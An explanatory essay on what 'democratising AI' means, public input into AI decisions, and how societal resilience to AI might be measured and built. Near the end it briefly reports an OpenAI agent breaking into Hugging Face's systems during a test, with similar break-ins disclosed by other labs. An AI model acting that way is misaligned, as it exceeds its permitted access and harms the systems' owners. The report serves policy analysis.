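# Democratising AI, AI resilience and public input into advanced AI

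## What do people mean by democratising AI?

"Democratising AI" has two main meanings. Some people mean that more people should be able to use, adapt or build artificial intelligence systems. Others mean that more people should influence or make the decisions about how companies and governments develop, release and control those systems. The phrase now often appears alongside "AI resilience", which means society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harms from AI. Resilience in this sense refers to hospitals, power grids and labour markets rather than to the software.

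In April 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which names five ideas to guide the company's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Under democratization, he promised to resist the concentration of power in a few hands. He also said that everyone should have access to AI and that democratic processes should settle the key decisions about it, so that these are "not just made by AI labs".

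Among the other principles, empowerment means giving users wide latitude to pursue their own ends, with caution where the risks are uncertain. Universal prosperity means cheap and plentiful AI, which Altman thinks requires huge amounts of infrastructure and perhaps new economic models from governments. Resilience starts from the premise that no single lab can ensure a good future. For example, Altman says that if a model makes it easier to create a new pathogen, society would need countermeasures that work on any pathogen. If models are good at hacking, defenders should use them to secure critical infrastructure first. He presents this as an extension of iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successively stronger models so that society can adjust to each. OpenAI (2026) used "AI resilience" more broadly in its June 2026 public policy agenda, where it also covered education, workforce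 transition and deepfakes.

The adaptability principle allows OpenAI to revise the others. Altman can imagine periods in which OpenAI trades some empowerment for more resilience, and he promises to be open about when, how and why the principles change. Being told about such a trade gives the public much less say than deciding on it would. Desmarais, in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, compared the list with OpenAI's 2018 document and found one old commitment missing. In 2018 the company had said it would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The new text emphasises spreading the technology widely.

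OpenAI's democratization principle has a plan for access, with cheaper computing, easier products and data centres around the world, but only one sentence on democratic decisions, which names no process. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* asks how such decisions would work while AI labs spend millions on political lobbying. It also notes that Altman contrasts power held by a few companies with power held by the people, and leaves out a market of many competing providers. If democratisation is judged by access, OpenAI can remain a central supplier and still describe itself as a force for decentralisation.

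### Four senses of the word

The term was ambiguous before OpenAI's list. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Seger, Ovadya and colleagues looked at how AI companies used the term and distinguished four senses: democratising AI's use, development, profits and governance.

Democratising use means making AI easier for a wide range of people to operate, through lower prices and simpler interfaces. ChatGPT is the obvious example. More than 1.2 billion people used it each week by early December 2026, and over 100 million of them, roughly one in twelve, paid, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story. Seger and colleagues pointed out that companies generally charge for their more powerful tools, so the weekly total may overstate how many people have access to those.

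Democratising development means helping more people take part in designing and building AI. Its advocates expect faster innovation, products that suit people whom a few Californian firms would overlook, and more outsiders looking for flaws in each model. Seger and colleagues describe BLOOM, a language model for 46 languages that over 1,000 volunteer developers built in a year. The present-day example is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reports in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Chinese developers in particular are releasing more of these models and that the models are easy to adopt.

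Democratising profits means spreading the wealth that AI companies earn, for example through taxation or philanthropy. Seger and colleagues also discuss a "Windfall Clause", under which a company commits in advance to give away a meaningful part of its profits in any year when they exceed a large share of world output, such as one percent. With world output above $100 trillion, a one percent threshold would mean profits of more than a trillion dollars a year. Present-day examples are more modest. OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, from November 2026, made commitments to the towns that host its data centres and proposed policies to help more Americans "share in the benefits". Its aims include jobs and the protection of local resources. This is a weak example of democratising profits, and it shows how loosely companies can use the language of sharing.

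Democratising governance means distributing influence over decisions about whether, how and by whom AI should be used, developed and shared. Voters in the United States did some of this on November 3, 2026. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres, the large computing facilities that run AI. Voters favoured limits in 40 of them, approving 27 restrictive measures, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and rejecting 13 that favoured the industry. Nine of the 40 were non-binding, but the rest had legal consequences, which few other exercises in public input on AI have had.

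Companies also use the term in its governance sense for measures that don't involve voters directly. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the foundations of democratic governance as common transparency and accountability rules for AI labs and stronger public institutions that test models before release. This use of the word is defensible because elected governments run those institutions, and Seger and colleagues include existing legislation and regulation among the ways to democratise governance. But it gives ordinary people only an indirect say over AI, like the one they have over banking supervision.

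### Where the senses conflict

Democratising the use, development or profits of AI always gives more people something, but democratising its governance may not, because a fair process can end in a decision to withhold it. Seger's *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratisation”?* gives speed limits, firearm restrictions and controls on medicines as familiar examples of democracies limiting what individuals may do.

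OpenAI argues that more computing capacity in the United States can lower the cost of delivering AI and put the tools in more people's hands. If that is right, a town that votes to ban data centres democratises the governance of AI but somewhat hinders the democratisation of its use. Voters in Monterey Park, a city in Los Angeles County, prohibited data centres citywide by 10,321 votes to 1,362, and only another vote can lift the ban, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. One city's ban will hardly raise the price of a chatbot, since a developer can build elsewhere, but bans in a few hundred cities might raise it.

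These votes were about data centres and should not be read as votes on AI models. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reported that voters were concerned about electricity costs, local control and the speed of the expansion. But it is easy to imagine a vote on the technology itself. The opinion article *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63 percent of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction until safeguards are in place. A referendum with that result would delay access to new models for everyone, including the 37 percent who did not favour a pause.

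The opposite conflict arises when a company widens access without asking anyone. Stability AI let anyone download its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and its chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, explained that he trusted the community more than a "centralised, unelected entity". Seger finds this ironic because one unelected company decided for everyone that the benefit of letting people make art with the program was worth the risk that they could fake damaging pictures of real people.

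When the senses of democratisation conflict, Seger and colleagues give priority to governance. They argue that wide use and wide development are good only insofar as the people affected by AI would endorse them, and that a democratic process is the way to find out. They would also prefer that people who simply mean "available to everyone" speak of broad accessibility, which is sound advice. Giving governance priority is more open to dispute, because anyone who regards access to information tools as a right will deny that a majority may vote it away. Seger and colleagues can partly answer this objection, since they count constitutional protections for individuals and minorities among democratic processes. It is harder for them to say who should decide. The voters of Monterey Park bear the noise and the load on the power grid, while most of the people who would have used the computing live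 elsewhere.

A more hostile reading holds that the senses of the term that concern access were never political. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) calls democratisation an economic agenda, in which businesses gain the use of AI while communities gain no control over it. It argues that large models need so much money, energy and organisation that only powerful bodies can run them, and everyone else leases access from the owner. This argument fits ChatGPT well but open-weight models badly, because a person who has downloaded the weights no longer depends on the owner's permission, although training a comparable model from scratch remains far out of reach. Researchers have not settled on a single meaning. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) still describes the term as covering many, possibly conflicting, goals, and addresses only governance.

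### How developers make and release a model

Knowing where decisions are made in developing a model helps show where the public could have a say. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The model begins as a very large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In the first stage of training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the network. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually comes next. After trillions of such steps, the model can continue almost any text, but it does not behave consistently towards people who ask it for help.

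The developer therefore trains it further. Staff write examples of good answers, people or other models grade the model's own attempts, and the program adjusts the weights to favour answers like those that earned high grades. A model specification, the developer's written account of how its model should behave, guides this training. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, calls its specification a constitution. A specification may set out when the model should refuse a request, whether it should volunteer opinions on contested political subjects, and whose instructions take priority when a user and the business that supplies the service want different things. It influences the model through the examples and grades, and the model may still depart from it. If members of the public propose a change to the specification, the model's behaviour will change only once the developer adopts the proposal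 and trains or instructs the model accordingly.

In Britain, the decision to release a model is largely the developer's. The government's AI Security Institute tests models, but it is not a regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute can access a model before release, or that any action will follow when the institute and the company disagree about safety. The committee lists the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the British framework. It wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

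The American position is less clear. In August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, which *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described as voluntary. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published it. The text was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. If Conner is right, officials share the release decision with the companies, under rules that the public cannot read.

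Release also comes in degrees. A developer can keep a model entirely in-house, let customers send it requests over the internet while the weights stay on its own computers, give the weights to approved researchers, or publish them. A developer that only hosts a model can later add a safeguard or switch it off, but no developer can recall weights that others have downloaded. Public input on an open-weight release therefore has to come before the release. Restricting the weights to approved recipients may not stop them from spreading. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to academics and others case by case, and they leaked within about a week, as Seger and colleagues recount.

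### Deliberation and choosing by lot

A poll or a referendum records what people think when they are asked. In deliberation, people learn about an issue and exchange reasons before they judge it. This takes days of each participant's time, so it cannot include everyone, and the organisers have to choose who takes part. If they invite volunteers, they get people with strong views or time to spare. Seger and colleagues say that what such a self-selected group produces may have only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy.

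The usual remedy is sortition, in which organisers choose participants by lottery and balance the draw to match the population. If a fifth of a region's residents are over 65, about 20 seats in a group of 100 go to people over 65. Organisers do the same for sex, education and whatever else they judge important. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen this way to study an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. Its members can question experts and interested parties, which matters for a subject as technical as AI. Whether anyone has to act on the recommendations depends on the authority that convened the assembly.

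The aim is legitimacy, which gives people good reason to accept a decision as rightfully made, even when they disagree with it. Seger and colleagues define it slightly differently, as a state of acceptance that the process was fair and well considered. The difference matters because a company could win acceptance through a well-publicised consultation that gave people no good reason to accept its decision.

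### Three claims for public input

People who want more public input into AI tend to rely on three different claims, and they often slide from one to another.

They may claim that public input improves decisions. Seger and colleagues argue this partly by analogy with the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which they attribute largely to BP's cost-cutting. They expect AI companies under fierce competition to make rash choices too. The analogy is a good argument for some check on the companies but a weaker one for public input, since a competent regulator might have stopped BP without consulting anybody. Supporting the claim would require cases in which outsiders' views, and not merely the need for someone else's approval, led to a better choice.

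Advocates of democratising AI may claim that public input makes society more resilient. Altman comes close to this when he writes that society must understand each new level of AI capability and "figure out the best path forward together". Public input might help because people who have taken part could recognise a danger sooner or trust an official warning more, and officials could learn whom a failure would hurt. Testing the claim would require evidence of how well communities prepare and recover, because a country could make excellent decisions about which models to release and still have hospitals that stop working in the first serious cyberattack.

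Or they may claim that people are owed input whatever its results. Altman is willing to accept some harm in exchange for AI's benefits, and Austin objects that "Nobody elected Altman to make that choice". This objection would hold even if Altman chose well. Experiments cannot refute it, but they can show whether a particular process gives people the influence they are supposedly owed.

The Monterey Park ban can be judged on all three counts. Its residents would have lived beside the data centre, so on the view that affected people should have a say, they were entitled to decide even if the project would have done them no harm. Whether they decided well depends on how it would have affected their air, water and electricity rates, weighed against the jobs and tax revenue they gave up. Even if they were entitled to decide and decided well, the city could still be no better prepared for a deepfake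 in its next election or an attack on its water system.

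## What is AI resilience, and how could it be measured?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines resilience by four things a society can do about a shock from AI. Resistance makes a shock less likely or less severe before it happens. Absorption keeps essential functions going during the shock, recovery restores normal service afterwards, and adaptation changes the system so that the next shock does less damage.

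A hospital can resist a cyberattack by requiring a second proof of identity besides the password, which makes staff accounts harder to break into. If its network is divided into separate parts, technicians can cut off the infected part while the wards keep working. Backups stored offline let them rebuild the infected part without paying a ransom. The hospital might adapt by reporting the attack to a body that passes the lesson on to other hospitals. For an AI-assisted biological attack, the equivalents are screening orders for synthetic DNA, contact tracing and quarantine, stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics, and stronger international rules on biosecurity.

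Few of these measures are new, but hardly any of their history involves AI. Bengio and colleagues took their examples from risks that did not involve AI, and they judge current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Cybersecurity teams have fairly mature procedures for responding to incidents, while algorithms that detect AI-generated content are at an early stage. For most measures, there is little concrete evidence that they work against harms from AI, and what works in one place may fail in another with a different language or income level.

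Weakness in one system can also make the systems that depend on it less resilient. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work. Assessing only the runways would have overstated the airports' resilience.

Resilience is easy to underfund, because whoever pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit. Microsoft and OpenAI put $2 million into a Societal Resilience Fund, and Britain's AI Security Institute offered seed grants worth up to £4 million in total. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but that covers several causes, including AI resilience.

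*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) made societal resilience a fourth main area of AI safety research, alongside risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, and control. The 2025 edition had only the other three. Resilience was added because a growing number of misuse and malfunction incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The chapter on resilience covers incident response, including shared reports like those rival aircraft manufacturers use to pool accident data, and identity credentials for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), so that people can trace what each agent did. Casper and Mindermann note that people get better at resilience through practice, but serious disruptions offer few chances to practise. They therefore want society to treat today's smaller harms as practice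 for larger ones.

The Singapore chapter also counts monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power, and for what, as part of resilience. This is a broad use of the word, since a government could use the same monitoring to stop a dangerous model from being built. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) extends the word differently, to the capacity of workers and organisations to keep functioning, with their purposes intact, as AI changes their jobs. Measuring AI resilience requires a narrower definition.

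### Adapting to AI as it is

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities developers create or how widely those capabilities spread. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests and limiting who may use it are therefore not adaptation but what the paper calls capability-modifying interventions. It compares these interventions to cutting carbon emissions, and adaptation to building flood defences. Under this definition, an independent audit that leads a company to postpone a release is not adaptation, although Bengio and colleagues list audits before deployment among their resilience measures.

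They think society will need to adapt more because restrictions on AI get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later another company, Mosaic, said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Restrictions can also block good uses. A model without virology knowledge is less useful to a bioterrorist, but also to a medical student.

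To show where adaptation can act, Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of five events: developers create a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and further damage follows. Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to their recipients. A criminal uses an AI model to write the messages, gets into an arms manufacturer's files, and sells the contents to a foreign state.

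Adaptation does not intervene in the first two events. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or less worthwhile, for example when companies hide their employees' contact details or governments punish offenders. *Defence* makes the messages less likely to succeed once they arrive, through staff training, automatic warnings and tight limits on who can open sensitive files. *Remedy* reduces the damage if they do succeed. For instance, the arms manufacturer could keep some false documents among the real ones to mislead whoever buys them.

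To see how these measures combine, suppose criminals make 1,000 phishing attempts against a town's residents in one year, 10 percent of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $1,000. The expected loss is the number of attempts times the success rate times the loss per success, or 1,000 × 0.10 × $1,000 = $100,000. The town then takes one measure of each type.

| Measures in place (invented figures) | Attempts | Success rate | Loss per success | Total loss |
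|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10% | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Avoidance | 800 | 10% | $1,000 | $80,000 |
| Avoidance and defence | 800 | 4% | $1,000 | $32,000 |
| Avoidance, defence and remedy | 800 | 4% | $500 | $16,000 |

Because the effects multiply (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16), the three imperfect measures together cut the loss by 84 percent. Multiplication also makes each measure hard to value separately. The remedy saves $16,000 when the town adds it last, but it would save $50,000 if it were the only measure.

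The sum leaves out the cost of the measures, and it may make the remedy look more effective than it is. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post by a co-author of *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, suggests insurance or compensation for phishing victims. If an insurer pays half of each loss, the victims lose $16,000, but the insurer loses the other $16,000, so the total loss is still $32,000. Insurance is still worth having, because a loss that would ruin one household is bearable when thousands share it. But the total would fall to $16,000 only through something like a bank freezing half of the stolen money in time.

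The example also depends on holding AI fixed. If a better model allows criminals to make 5,000 attempts instead of 800, the loss goes back to $100,000 with every measure still in place. The town now has to notice and do something about it, and this is what Bernardi and colleagues mean by resilience. They define it as society's capacity to keep repeating a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that advanced AI creates or worsens.
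2. Find possible responses and evaluate them.
3. Put the suitable ones into practice and measure how well they work, which leads back to the first step.

By this definition, the $16,000 shows how well the town has adapted so far, while the town's resilience is how quickly and how well it would respond to the 5,000 attempts. A neighbouring town that loses $30,000 a year could be more resilient if it checks its losses every month and can change its defences within a week.

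Any of the steps can fail. With smoking, the delay came at the third step, as society took decades to act after people widely understood the harm. With AI, the first step may be harder because its part in causing harm is often indirect. Some remedies are much more plausible than others. A government can rerun an election if there is robust evidence that AI-generated fakes distorted it, and Bernardi and colleagues cite reruns in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia. For a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, they propose that government agencies remove harmful AI systems from critical roles. That would work only if the agencies had kept the power that the rest of society had given away.

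### Assessing a country

Nobody can wait for a disaster to find out how resilient a country is. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose to estimate it in advance from indicators, as researchers already do for natural disasters. They take four concepts from that research:

- *Vulnerability* means the background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm, such as poor public health or heavy reliance on digital services.
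- *Coping capacity* means the resources and systems for responding to a shock and recovering from it in the immediate aftermath.
- *Adaptive capacity* means the policies and other measures that prepare for risks, or reduce them, over the medium to long term.
- *Transformative capacity* means the ability to change institutions or structures fundamentally. Gandhi and colleagues count it as part of adaptive capacity for now.

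Gandhi and colleagues choose indicators in two steps. They first define the outcome they care about and work out, from the likely chain of causes, which capacities would affect it. They then look for a measurable proxy for each capacity. For example, a country under cyberattack needs cybersecurity professionals. They suggest estimating how many a country has from its number of users on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The estimate would be rough, since many GitHub users are students and hobbyists. Other possible indicators are how quickly organisations install security updates and the size of a country's medicine stockpiles. The data can come from official statistics or from questionnaires for officials and experts.

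Some difficulties are conceptual. A weak hospital system makes a country both more vulnerable and less able to cope, so an assessor could count the same weakness twice. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society did not respond at all. This would have cleanly separated vulnerability from the ability to cope, but they decided it would be too difficult to measure. It is also unclear how much weight each indicator should get, such as how many extra doses of antibiotics would make up for a shortage of nurses.

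They tried the framework on Australia using public data, but did not attempt an overall score. They found things to improve, including stockpiles for health emergencies, screening of purchases that could be used in a chemical or biological attack, and the government's own cybersecurity. But they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had neither a defined ideal nor scores for other countries to compare it with. Many of their sources were international rankings, in which a country can rank high because others are worse prepared.

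Gandhi and colleagues suggest that AI developers could use such assessments before release, for instance by making a model refuse more requests where cyber defences are weak. A poor assessment could then reduce AI access for a country's residents. So it matters who chooses the indicators, and Gandhi and colleagues think the people affected should help decide which risks to include.

### Assessing a company

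Gandhi and colleagues had measured a society so that companies could take its condition into account. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) instead used the framework to examine how a company's decisions about AI agents make society more or less resilient. It has 16 indicators, mostly drawn from a list of recommended practices by the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. Four concern vulnerability, such as how much agents may do without human approval. Four concern coping, such as whether the company can halt an agent and whether it repairs the harm that agents cause. The other eight concern adaptive capacity, and range from outside testing to public reports of incidents.

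Simons and colleagues tried the method on Microsoft, searching 21 of its public documents for 306 keywords and sorting 142 relevant excerpts by indicator. This produced a written profile, which they say is not a score. Coverage was best for giving each agent a verifiable identity, testing capabilities and providing security products, all things Microsoft sells or needs anyway. It was weaker where a commitment might hurt business, as with fixed limits on what Microsoft will deploy, emergency shutdowns, redress for people harmed and disclosure of incidents. For example, Microsoft does not rule out deploying a model that reaches its "critical" risk level, but subjects it to further review and mitigation. Simons and colleagues also found that Microsoft was adding to society's vulnerability by promoting increasingly autonomous "digital workers".

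One would expect this pattern from commercial incentives, although a single company is not enough to establish it. The profile covers only what Microsoft has published, so it may miss safeguards that exist and include some that do not work. Sorting the excerpts also involved judgement. Simons and colleagues write that the documents do not discuss rapid intervention, yet under that indicator they list automatic checks that detect and stop an agent's risky actions. They leave to later research whether independent readers would sort the excerpts the same way.

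### Returning to normal or absorbing the unexpected

Simons and colleagues worry that "resilience" could become an empty buzzword. They note that technology companies have used it to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation, and critics can object that it shifts responsibility onto the people told to adjust. To give the word more substance, they go back to its use in ecology, where it does not mean returning to normal quickly.

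Holling (1973) distinguished stability from resilience in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*. A system is stable if it returns to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. A system is resilient if it can absorb change while keeping the same relationships between its parts. Holling thought resilience mattered more than constancy for any system "continually confronted by the unexpected".

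Holling's best example is the spruce budworm, an insect in the forests of eastern Canada. Predators and parasites keep it very rare for decades at a time. But when several dry years coincide with plenty of mature fir trees, it multiplies too fast for its natural enemies to control. It destroys most of the mature firs, until it runs short of food and its population collapses. Spruce and birch, which the firs would otherwise have crowded out, can then grow, and young firs grow up again among them. There had been six such outbreaks since the early 1700s. The forest is highly unstable, and Holling argued that this instability makes it resilient.

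The reverse can happen too. Fishing fleets on the Great Lakes took large catches of sturgeon, herring and whitefish for years, with no sign in the catches that the populations were close to collapse. The populations then crashed suddenly, and they did not return to their old numbers when fishing eased. Holling explained such cases by saying that a system can recover only from within a certain range of conditions, which he called a domain of attraction. Outside that range, it settles into a different state.

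A government could similarly misread a low and steady number of cyber incidents. The country's defences might be strong, or every hospital and bank might rely on the same excellent security software and fail together if that software failed. Getting back to normal quickly after an attack may also restore the weakness that let it succeed. Gandhi and colleagues recognise this tension, since coping preserves an existing system while adaptation and transformation may require people to give it up. Bengio and colleagues include both recovering and adapting in their definition, so it does not settle which should take priority when they conflict.

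The ecological sense also has a drawback. Holling's forest persists even when most of its mature firs die. A society could likewise keep all its institutions through an AI disaster that ruined a large minority of its members, and few people would call that a success. A measure of AI resilience therefore has to include harm to people as well as the survival of institutions.

### Why a score cannot yet predict a crisis

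The best test so far of indicators like these comes from pandemics. The Global Health Security Index, which scores countries' preparedness for health emergencies, came out in October 2019, just before COVID-19. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published attempts to test the index against the pandemic concluded that it had failed. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared it with a second preparedness measure and found a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two measures' correlations with deaths per million people were only 0.31 and 0.37, and both were positive, meaning that countries with higher scores tended, if anything, to report more deaths.

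*The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) compared index scores with death rates in the larger European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates (−0.55). The scores had not changed, so an analyst could have reached opposite conclusions about the index depending on the month.

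It also depended on how researchers counted deaths, because well-prepared countries probably record a larger share of theirs. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found no link between preparedness and lower reported death rates 300 days after each country's first case. After correcting for undercounting and for age, it found that each additional 10 percent on the index was associated with about 10 percent fewer deaths, although the uncertainty ranged from no reduction to almost 20 percent. The index may therefore have had some predictive value, but testing it took a global pandemic and several years of argument over the data.

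Even a good list of resources doesn't show whether anyone will use them well. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that most preparedness measures capture political leadership and public trust badly. They still defend the measures, on the ground that these are meant to show governments what is missing, such as a laboratory or a stockpile, rather than to forecast deaths. This is a reasonable defence of using the Australian assessment as a list of things to fix. But saying that a missing stockpile matters is still a claim about cause and effect, which someone has to check.

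Hardly anyone has tested whether scores for AI resilience predict real outcomes. Gandhi and colleagues used the Global Health Security Index in their assessment of Australia, so the doubts about that index also apply to their assessment. They found no cybersecurity index with equally useful detail. Simons and colleagues suggest comparing companies' profiles with databases of AI incidents to see whether companies that cover more indicators have fewer or milder failures, but they leave that to future research. In the meantime, drills may be more informative than scores. Bernardi and colleagues mention rehearsing how to restart a power grid after an attack. Similarly, a hospital can run its wards from offline backups for a day to find out whether they work, at least for the kind of failure the organisers had in mind.

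## Can resilience replace limits on which AI is built or released?

A hospital that can run its wards from offline backups is safer from a cyberattack whichever AI model helped the attackers. By contrast, a developer can train only its own model to refuse requests about dangerous viruses, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train the refusals out of it. If a capability is going to spread anyway, society needs defences outside the model, such as at DNA suppliers and in hospital networks. Whether these defences could replace limits on AI depends largely on whether they can be ready in time.

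### The OpenAI Foundation's programme

The best-funded attempt to build such defences comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to the Foundation in March 2026 to run its resilience work, and in June he explained the programme in *Resilience in the age of AI*. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on technical alignment, or getting a model to do what people intend. He now considers alignment only part of the problem. He told the journalist Alex Heath in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) that even the safest models would not solve job losses.

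The programme starts with four areas. In biology, Zaremba wants defences that don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, such as indoor air cleaning, protective equipment and earlier detection of new outbreaks. In cybersecurity, the Foundation plans to concentrate on organisations that society depends on but that can't spend as much on defence as large companies. In the third area, it wants to support independent evaluation of AI models and more alignment research. The fourth area is AI's effect on young people, starting with research because families and schools have little evidence to guide them.

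Zaremba's programme includes work on evaluation and alignment, which fits poorly with the hope that resilience will make limits on models unnecessary. Bernardi and colleagues would not call alignment research adaptation, because it changes what the models do. The programme therefore does not treat outside defences as a complete substitute for safer models.

In June the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. Zaremba gives no timetable for its $25 billion pledge beyond "the years ahead". The Foundation's total giving across all programmes has grown quickly. It gave about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*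 (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report. The share going to resilience is hard to track because in the autumn the Foundation's home page still linked to the June essay as its latest news on the subject.

Some details of one resilience grant are public. The Foundation gave $17.2 million to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. Its method, metagenomic sequencing, reads whatever genetic material is in a sample, so it can detect an engineered virus that isn't on any list of known threats. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* describes its aim of cutting the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three. Most of the gain should come from faster transport, automated lab work and better use of computing, rather than from new science. The lab could already process more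 than 80 samples a week, but had run well below that because supplies were expensive.

How much those eleven days help depends on how fast a disease spreads. If infections doubled every three days (an invented figure), an outbreak would grow about thirteenfold in eleven days, since 2^(11/3) ≈ 12.7. With the earlier warning, health officials might have to find 1,000 infected people instead of 13,000. But a warning helps only if officials act on it and have the tests, masks and drugs they need. SecureBio also says that a system that could robustly protect a whole country would need significantly more money.

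### The comparison with fire and electricity

Zaremba argues that societies have done this before. Fire burned down cities until people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes. After Thomas Edison's power station lit Manhattan in 1882, electricity killed workers and bystanders, and some cities debated whether to abandon it. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing laboratories and a national electrical code eventually made it safe enough for a child to use a light switch. "There is no way to align fire," Zaremba told Heath. Heath thinks the word "resilience" presents AI's advance as inevitable and something to withstand.

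But much of this history is about limits. Fire departments respond to fires that have already started, but building codes prohibit some buildings before anyone moves in, and electrical codes do the same for wiring. The nearest equivalent for AI would be rules about which models a company may release. Governments can also regulate frontier AI at its source, which they never could with fire, because anyone can light a fire but only a few companies can train a frontier model. That may change once cheaper models catch up.

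Zaremba accepts that resilience to AI has to develop within years, whereas resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades. He takes this as a reason to start building defences now. It is also a reason to delay the most dangerous capabilities, because a defence that takes ten years to build is little help against a model that arrives in two.

### Learning from each release

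OpenAI responds to the problem of speed with iterative deployment. Between releases, the company watches how people use the current model and adjusts its safeguards, while schools, companies and governments get used to what the model does. Altman traces the strategy to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in stages in 2019 because it worried about the consequences. He now thinks the worry was misplaced, but says it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

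In June 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued that the public's direct experience of AI is part of safety. If he is right, giving more people access to AI also makes society more resilient, and a company that sells access improves safety by gaining users.

Using AI can help people learn to deal with its harms. A teacher who has used a chatbot knows that it can write a plausible essay, and a bank clerk who has heard a cloned voice may be harder to fool with one. People learn well from experience when harms start small, happen often and are easy to recognise, as with fraud. A bank sees thousands of attempts, can compare the ones that worked with the ones that failed, and can change its checks within weeks. Most individual losses are small enough for the bank to refund.

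Some harms appear too slowly or are too hard to trace for society to correct in time. If chatbots damage children's social development, the effect may take years to appear, and researchers will have to separate it from the effects of phones, schools and everything else. By then those children will have grown up. With an engineered pandemic, there may be no small early cases to learn from. Nobody can recall a virus once it is released, and the first such pandemic could kill millions.

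Ordinary use may also fail to reveal what a model does in unusual conditions. In July 2026, during a test, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). SecureBio notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed similar break-ins within about a month. People using ChatGPT for everyday tasks would not have discovered this behaviour. The break-ins support gradual development under close observation, but they are poor evidence for Lehane's claim, because the lesson came from tests rather than the public's experience.

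Iterative deployment gives society enough time to adapt only if the time between releases is longer than adaptation takes. Developers choose when to release models under pressure from competitors. Each release may also help a capability spread, because rivals can train their own models on the released model's answers.

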